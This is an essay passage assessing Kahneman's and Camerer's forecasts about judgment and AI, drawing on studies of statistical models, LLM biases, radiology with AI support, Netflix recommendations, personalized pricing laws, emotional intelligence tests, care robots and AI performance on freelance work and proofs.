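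Dawes's data allow a rough test of how much noise matters. He compared judges with models of the judges, which apply each judge's own weights consistently, and with formulas that weight every standardized feature equally. He also tried random weights, choosing only each feature's direction in advance (better grades count in an applicant's favor, for instance). The figures are correlations with the true outcome, where 0 means the predictions are useless and 1 means they are perfect.

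| Prediction | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later success at Oregon, by the admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Illinois students' grades, by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Illinois students' grades, by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Neurosis or psychosis, by clinical psychologists | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
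| Values assigned to ellipses, by experimental subjects | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

For the Oregon committee, removing inconsistency added 0.06, and replacing the committee's weights with equal ones added another 0.23. Random weights would have worked better than the committee's own. Removing inconsistency accounted for 0.17 of the 0.27 gain among the Illinois students, half the gain for the clinical psychologists, and less than half in the remaining two cases.

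This is awkward for Kahneman, who took the success of these models as a sign that a major limitation on people is "not bias, it is just noise", because in all five cases the judges also weighted the features badly. But the data can't refute his larger claim. Constant bias doesn't affect a correlation, so a committee that overrates everyone by a full point has the same correlation as one that doesn't. The Oregon committee's figure also used its members' average rating, which had already removed some of the noise. And if the members each weight the features badly in different ways, they will disagree about the same applicant. Kahneman could reasonably count that disagreement as noise too, even though a model of each member would preserve it.

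The Oregon sample is weak evidence. It consists of 111 students whom the committee had admitted and who had not left for nonacademic reasons, so nobody could check the ratings of rejected applicants. The correlation of 0.19 comes from only 23 students, because the committee's rating scale changed from year to year. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.56, which includes the result for equal weights. The study measured success by faculty ratings from 1969, and Camerer points out that some of those raters had probably rated the same people as applicants.

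Camerer describes the 0.48 as cross-validated, meaning checked on data not used for fitting. In Dawes's paper, the cross-validated figure is 0.38, for weights fitted by regression. Equal weights beat fitted ones here because there were too few students to fit the weights well, so the regression formula overfitted.

Camerer's chapter includes evidence that models of the judge omit useful information. They leave out the residual, the part of a judgment that the formula can't reproduce. In the few studies that allowed a check, only about 40% of the variance in the residuals was unreliable noise. The other 60% was consistent, but it could reflect bias rather than insight, as when an interviewer marks down every applicant with a certain accent. Blattberg and Hoch's 1990 study of managers' forecasts of product sales and coupon use provides stronger evidence. The managers' residuals had a correlation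 of about 0.30 with actual outcomes, so the managers knew something that the statistical model didn't include.

How the features are coded can matter as much as who judges them. Libby asked 43 loan officers to say which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74% of the firms, and models fitted to the officers' judgments were right about 72%. Goldberg then rescaled some skewed financial ratios and refitted the models, after which 72% of the models were more accurate than the officers they were based on. Dawes added that the ratio of assets to liabilities alone gave the right answer 80% of the time.

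### A program that watches someone choose

Kahneman wanted to extend this method from predictions to choices, with a program that learns what someone prefers and then chooses without the noise. Two questions from an experiment he ran with Tversky show what can go wrong. In one, people receive $1,000 and choose between a sure $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more, and most take the sure $500. In the other, they receive $2,000 and choose between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000, and most take the gamble. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) uses both questions to test LLMs.

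Both questions offer the same choice, between $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. If someone answers this way every time, the reversal isn't noise, and a program that removes noise will reproduce it. To do better, the program would need information about which answer was the mistake. The person may want security and have gambled rashly because of the word "loss". Or they may really mind losses more than anything else, in which case neither answer is a mistake. Both explanations fit the choices, so a thousand more choices of the same kind would confirm the pattern without showing which explanation is right. The program could get better evidence by showing the person that the two questions are equivalent and asking again.

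Inconsistency is still a useful warning sign. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) prove that if there is only one best way to serve a person's goal, a system that always serves it must behave identically when irrelevant wording changes. But a system can be consistent without serving the person's goal, like a shopping program that always buys the most expensive item.

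### LLMs as noise-free judges

LLMs look promising as the kind of judge Kahneman had in mind because engineers can turn down the randomness in their answers. Bini and colleagues note that an LLM's output is deterministic when the randomness setting is zero. But an LLM is still noisy in practice if its answers depend on how a case is worded, because people rarely describe a case in the same words twice.

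Dong and colleagues gave LLMs seven standard economic tasks and varied only their framing and style. Rules that described a model's choices under some wordings often predicted its choices less well under others. Prompting the models to reason in writing helped on average but not always, and DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason, did better. Most of the models were small, and all are now old.

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested 12 LLMs, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on choices between a standard and a premium product. The average LLM was more than twice as likely to choose the premium one when the prompt suggested pleasure as when it suggested practicality. Neither larger models nor written reasoning reliably reduced the effect.

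Some of this is probably good service, since a shopper who mentions wanting a treat has told the model something relevant. That cue raised the rate of premium choices by 248%. A cleaner test compares paying with a gift card to paying from a checking account, where the shopper keeps any unspent balance either way. This difference should matter much less, but it still raised the rate by 36%.

Bini and colleagues tested for human biases by asking each model 16 questions from psychology 100 times. Their four main models were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, so the results describe an earlier generation. Six of the questions were about preferences, such as the pair about gains and losses, and the models gave mostly human-like, irrational answers to three to five of them, depending on the model. The other ten were about beliefs and had correct statistical answers, and the models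 gave mostly rational answers to between five and all ten. Newer and larger models were more rational about beliefs but more human-like about preferences.

The results on beliefs support Kahneman's guess that a robot would be better than people at statistical reasoning. The questions are well known, so the models may have learned some of the answers, but Bini and colleagues also had LLMs forecast new random series. The larger models did well one step ahead, but at five steps they expected patterns to persist for too long, as people do.

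The biases were hard to correct. Telling an LLM to think of itself as a rational investor increased rational answers by only 4.3% on preferences and 3.3% on beliefs. On three questions about prospect theory, rational answers fell by about 29% when the researchers gave the models a summary of the human errors the theory describes and told them to avoid those errors.

LLMs have also shown overconfidence, the bias that Camerer set out to explain. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people were about as accurate as the more advanced LLMs but far less overconfident. A bias matters more in software than in people. If a thousand loan officers each have their own prejudices, some of these will cancel out across a country, but a thousand banks that use the same LLM will all make the same mistake about the same kind of borrower.

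### Replacing people or assisting them

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave professional radiologists an AI's predictions and let them decide. The predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information.

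To see why the second error matters, suppose a patient has a 10% chance of a disease, or odds of 1 to 9, and a shadow on the scan multiplies the odds by six. The odds become 6 to 9, or a 40% chance. If the AI raises an alarm because of the same shadow, the alarm adds almost no new evidence. A radiologist who treats the alarm as new evidence multiplies the odds by six again and gets 36 to 9, or an 80% chance.

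The radiologists did perform better when they had information about the patient's background, which the AI lacked. This qualifies Oskamp's finding that readers gained almost nothing from five pages about someone's life. People can benefit from more information when it is relevant to the question. Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, it is usually best to give each case either to a person or to the AI.

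A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women was more encouraging. Gommers and colleagues reported in The Lancet in January 2026 that radiologists with AI support found 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI support, but the difference was not statistically significant. Because screening can also find cancers that would never have caused harm, there is still some doubt about how much the extra detections helped.

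The two results are compatible because the AI was used differently. In Sweden, its risk score determined whether one radiologist or two would read a mammogram, and it marked suspicious areas. Much of the benefit could therefore have come from directing attention to the right places, which doesn't require anyone to combine two probabilities correctly. The trial compared AI-supported reading with ordinary reading, so it didn't test whether the AI would have done better alone, and Kahneman's advice to replace people depends on that.

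In the 2025 study of overconfidence, input from an LLM made people's answers more accurate but more than doubled their overconfidence. The gain in accuracy could outweigh the added overconfidence for someone taking a quiz, but perhaps not for an investor deciding how much to borrow.

Grove and Meehl criticized professionals who said they used both clinical judgment and statistics, because they thought this compromise avoided the practical question of how to combine the facts. Blattberg and Hoch answered that question by averaging each manager's forecast with the statistical model's, and the average was substantially more accurate than the model alone. The managers contributed what only they knew, without having to decide how much to trust the model.

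## AI in use and in tests against people

Camerer's third idea was a forecast about products, and Kahneman closed with forecasts about what AI would be able to do. By late 2026 there was evidence on most of these forecasts, though some of it is limited.

### Recommendations on Netflix

Camerer called recommender systems a "behavioral prosthetic" for limited attention and memory, because people can't want a film they have never heard of. His example was Netflix, whose software combines a member's viewing history with other people's opinions and the properties of each film. It then fills the home page with rows such as "Because You Watched", which lists titles similar to one the member liked. If this works, members should more often find something to watch before they lose interest.

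Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, used the choices of two million American Netflix members to estimate how much personalized recommendations affect engagement. According to their model, engagement would fall by 12% if Netflix simply recommended its most popular titles, and by 4% if it went back to the algorithm it used ten years earlier.

In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) describe a large experiment at Netflix. For 60 days in early 2025, the company froze the recommender for some members and gave others every improvement its engineers made. The two groups together had 8.56 million subscribers. Members with the improved version watched 0.37% more hours. Plays per visit, the measure closest to Camerer's example, rose by 0.47%. Members also stayed with 1.3% more titles for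 at least half an hour and gave 0.57% more thumbs-up ratings, while the average title suited them about as well as before. These effects are small, but they come from two months of routine work on a system that was already good. Both research teams worked for Netflix.

Whether the extra viewing is good for people depends on how one interprets a single number in Aridor and colleagues' theory. In that theory, a member picks the title with the highest value of

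U + b

where U is what the title is truly worth to the member and b is a bonus that only a recommended title gets. If no title scores above zero, the member does something else. Suppose that a hit comedy is worth −2 to someone, a less famous thriller is worth −0.5, and b is 1. If Netflix recommends the comedy, it scores −1 and the member switches off. If Netflix recommends the thriller, it scores 0.5 and the member watches it.

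Aridor and colleagues interpret b as saved effort, so the thriller was worth watching but not worth searching for. But b could also reflect a large picture attracting someone who would be better off sleeping. The viewing data would look the same in both cases. Zielnicki and colleagues use a similar bonus but decline to make precise claims about its value to users, because different explanations of the bonus would have different implications for welfare.

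### What people want on reflection

One way to separate the two explanations is to ask people what they want and compare their answers with what keeps them engaged. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults built their own social media news feeds. Their feeds overlapped less with the engagement-maximizing feed than random feeds did. If engagement were only a rough guide to what these users wanted, the overlap should still have been greater than chance. Their feeds also did not shut out opposing political views, a common worry about letting people choose.

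In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants preferred a feed based on an interview about their wishes 48% of the time and a baseline feed 29% of the time, with no preference in the remaining cases. A more structured manual method did little better than the baseline (33% against 28%). Because participants judged finished feeds, the study partly answers the objection that people may ask for the feed they think they ought to want. These results fit Camerer's view that people have incomplete preferences and need help assembling them.

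The evidence from shopping looks more favorable. According to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues found that consumers gained substantially from personalized rankings compared with a list of bestsellers, though some gained much more than others. The retailer was Wayfair, which sells furniture. People are presumably less likely to buy a sofa on impulse than to watch one more video, so engagement should reflect satisfaction more closely there.

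Camerer's forecast about recommender systems is therefore partly correct. These systems do make up for limited attention, but on social media, software that maximizes engagement can lead people away from what they say they want. One reason, which Camerer and his co-authors later gave in *AI Behavioral Science* (Jackson, Mei and colleagues, 2025), is that the for-profit companies designing many of these systems do not bear the costs of their side effects.

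### Who gains from personalized prices

Camerer was gloomier about personalized pricing. He expected companies to develop it quickly and conjectured that it would harm consumers overall in many industries.

The best experiment comes from ZipRecruiter, an online recruiting company. Dubé and Misra (2022), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, had it quote random monthly prices to new business customers. They used LASSO to find which customer features predicted price sensitivity, and tested the resulting prices in a second experiment. Personalized prices raised expected profit by 19% compared with the most profitable single price, $327. They lowered total consumer surplus, the difference between what customers would be willing to pay and what they do pay, but more than 60% of customers gained.

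Most customers can gain while the group as a whole loses, because the others may lose more than those customers gain. If six customers save $20 each and four pay $60 more each, the group is $120 worse off. At ZipRecruiter, the customers who gained tended to be smaller companies.

The $327 baseline makes personalized pricing look somewhat better for customers than it is. ZipRecruiter had been charging everyone $99, so a customer who "gained" compared with $327 might still have paid far more than before. The company also learned from the experiment that it could raise its price for everyone, and it soon did, to $249.

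Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?* summarizes a ride-hailing study with a similar result. The study simulated personalized prices rather than testing them on riders. Compared with uniform prices, total consumer surplus fell by 2–3%, but 62.5% of riders were better off. Riders who were willing to pay more for a shorter wait were worse off.

Both studies support Camerer's conjecture about overall harm, although the harm to riders is modest. They provide less evidence about habitual buyers. Someone who would pay a lot does not necessarily buy out of habit, and ZipRecruiter's customers were all new, so they had no habits for the company to exploit.

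Camerer also expected savvy customers to gain by fooling the algorithm. In *Strategic Responses to Personalized Pricing and Demand for Privacy* (2023), participants filled in a survey, knowing that a statistical model would use their answers to set their price. They could manipulate the price, but much less successfully when the survey was only loosely related to the product. People can easily guess that praising a product might raise its price, but have much more trouble guessing what their taste in movies reveals. Savvy customers will probably lose some of their advantage as companies use data less closely related to their products.

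### How far personalized pricing has spread

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law in the United States, has studied companies that sell pricing tools. In January 2025, FTC staff (2025) published early findings based on documents from six such companies, including Mastercard and McKinsey. Together the six had at least 250 clients, among them grocery stores, clothing retailers and online casinos. Several of the companies said their tools raised clients' revenue by 2–5%.

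One of the staff's examples matches Camerer's prediction about habit almost exactly. A pharmacy could leave its regular customers out of a promotion because they would buy anyway, and send discount codes to people who seldom shop there. In another example, a shop concludes that a customer is a new parent and puts expensive baby thermometers at the top of the search results. The listed prices are the same for everyone, but the shop uses its recommender system to get the parent to pay more.

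These examples are hypothetical. Some of the tools set prices for a whole store rather than for individuals, some companies denied that their tools individualized prices, and the staff had no definitive findings on what happened to prices. Andrew Ferguson, a commissioner who has since become the FTC's chairman, dissented from the release and accused the agency of rushing to meet a political deadline.

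The evidence on personalized pricing had not improved much by November 2026. Henning and Camerer wrote that year that people increasingly face it, but gave no figures. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) reports that grocers, airlines and ride-sharing companies are widely believed to use it, but that public evidence is limited. In October the FTC ordered nine companies, including Uber and Walmart, to explain how they use personal data in setting prices and pay.

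Lawmakers have begun restricting the practice while these questions remain open. Maryland passed the first state law against it in April 2026, which covers food retailers and took effect on October 1. Connecticut, New Jersey and Seattle followed, and on November 12 the New York City Council voted 44 to 5 for a ban with fines of up to $1,000 per violation. A New York State bill was still waiting for the governor's signature in mid-November, but according to the law firm Steptoe, the state already requires sellers to disclose when they have used personal data to set a price.

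In August, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy on personalized pricing, the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) reports. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the agency says it cannot prohibit the practice in all circumstances but will act when it breaks existing law.

Dubé and Misra's results suggest that partial bans could hurt consumers. When they restricted the data that ZipRecruiter could use, total consumer surplus sometimes fell even further. A complete ban would avoid that further loss, but it would take away the lower prices that most customers got.

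Camerer's forecast has partly come true. The tools have spread, and the best studies find some overall harm to consumers. But no one knows how many shoppers pay individual prices, and his prediction about habitual buyers is still largely untested.

### Can companies justify the difference?

Camerer's intuition, which comes from work by Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, is that people accept price differences when they come with a small change in the product or a good explanation. He recalls Kahneman and Thaler joking that a restaurant could charge more on Saturday nights if it hired a mariachi band, even if most diners disliked mariachi. He suggests that a company might defend high prices for some customers as a way of helping those who can't afford them.

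A direct test would be to give shoppers different explanations for the same price difference and see which ones they accept. The new laws provide only indirect evidence, but it tends to support Camerer's view. MultiState's *State Surveillance Pricing Laws Spread as Maryland Leads the Way* says that state bills usually exempt loyalty programs, discounts open to many people, and price differences that reflect costs. New York City's bill also exempts discounts for veterans and students. A shop could openly explain all of these differences to a customer. The laws forbid prices based on a private estimate of what someone will pay, a practice that one consumer advocate told Smalley was "viscerally offensive".

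Exemptions can also come from lobbying. According to Consumer Reports, advocates complain that Maryland's law is full of exceptions favored by industry. So the intuition is plausible, but it has not been tested on the people it concerns.

### Emotional intelligence and emotional contact

Kahneman expected robots to have much higher emotional intelligence than people. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six LLMs five standard tests in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*. A typical question describes a situation, such as a colleague taking credit for someone's idea, and asks what the person feels or should do. The LLMs answered 81% correctly on average, compared with 56% for people. ChatGPT-4 then wrote new versions of the tests, which were about as difficult for people as the originals.

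Kahneman's forecast has proved correct on tests of this kind. But the questions were in writing and had agreed answers, so they don't test his claim that AI reads faces better than people do. They also don't show how well a machine would respond to a friend who says she is fine when she isn't.

His dispute with Yann LeCun was about whether people would want emotional contact with a machine. Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 participants. Participants described an emotional experience and received a sympathetic reply written by an LLM. The researchers told some of them that a person had written it, and those participants found the reply more empathic and supportive. Participants also tended to choose a human over an AI when they wanted emotional engagement.

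LeCun can argue from the effect of the label that people were valuing the idea that somebody had understood them and cared, since the words were equally good. Kahneman can point out that people did respond to the words, which were good enough to pass as a person's. Other experiments favor LeCun. Henning and Camerer cite research in which people gave up money to avoid bargaining with an AI, and felt less guilty about exploiting an AI than about exploiting a human.

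The evidence so far favors LeCun, but he said "always", and these experiments mostly tested people who had not grown up with such machines. A preference that depends on a label could weaken as the label becomes ordinary.

### Robots that care for the old

Kahneman imagined many old people preferring a friendly robot to care from their children. The trials so far have tested much simpler machines. In *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms*, Moyle and colleagues (2017) studied 415 residents of 28 Australian care homes. Some spent time with Paro, a furry robot seal that moves and responds to touch, some with the same seal with its robotic features switched off, and others received their usual care. The working robot held residents' attention better than the switched-off one and improved their mood somewhat compared with usual care. The switched-off seal also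 made residents less emotionally flat, so some of the benefit came from having something soft to hold.

Care robots have spread slowly even in Japan, which has spent heavily on them. Wright (2023), in *Inside Japan's long experiment in automating elder care*, cites a 2019 survey of more than 9,000 care institutions in which only about 10% had introduced a robot. He also found that robots could create work for staff, who had to move, clean and supervise them.

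Kahneman's forecast remains untested, because none of this involves a robot with a personality, which is what he had in mind. LLMs now make the conversation possible, but most care also involves lifting, washing and dressing. A fair test would have to offer old people a real choice between the robot and a visit from their children.

### Wisdom as broad framing

Wisdom in general is hard to measure, but Kahneman's definition of it as broad framing is fairly precise. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked people to make two decisions together:

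- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

Most people took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. Together, those choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite choices give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether they win or lose. People missed this because they looked at each decision separately.

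An LLM should have no trouble adding up the outcomes when told to. Noticing without a hint that two decisions should be considered together is harder, as when someone asks about a car loan on Monday and a risky investment on Thursday.

The closest evidence goes against Kahneman's forecast. Bini and colleagues found that newer and larger LLMs gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences. These included the pair about $1,000 and $2,000, where people go wrong by ignoring the total. But the models date from 2024, so the forecast is untested on current ones.

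### Is anything reserved for humans?

The Remote Labor Index is relevant to Kahneman's general claim because it uses real work. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, about twice the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

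This is better evidence for Kahneman's view than Go was, because no fixed rules determine whether a client will be happy with an animation. But each project comes with a brief, so the index doesn't measure whether an agent can work out what a business needs.

Mathematics has provided successes of another kind. Aaronson (November 2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, discusses AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities that one can calculate from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, they are

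determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

The determinant and the permanent of a table are both sums of products, and the number of products grows rapidly with the size of the table. The determinant has a shortcut, but the proofs show that no comparable one exists for the permanent. The number of additions and multiplications the permanent requires grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. Anthropic released its proof on November 23 and OpenAI followed, both with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Mathematicians had tried for more than forty years, so there was no existing answer to imitate.

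Each such success removes a task from the list of things that only humans can do. Failures are weaker evidence because the claim is about what AI will do eventually. Claude Fable 5.2 fell short on 59% of the freelance projects, but that does not refute the claim, and neither did the 97.5% failure rate a year earlier. The claim has held up so far, but it is very hard to prove wrong. Decades without progress on some task, despite plenty of data and effort, would count against it, and nine years is too short to check for that.

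The claim is also about ability, so it doesn't settle what people want humans to do. Chess programs have been stronger than any human player for about two decades, yet people still follow tournaments between humans. Rubin and colleagues' participants valued the same sympathetic words more when they thought a person had written them, which wouldn't be true of an LLM's words even if a better model improved them.
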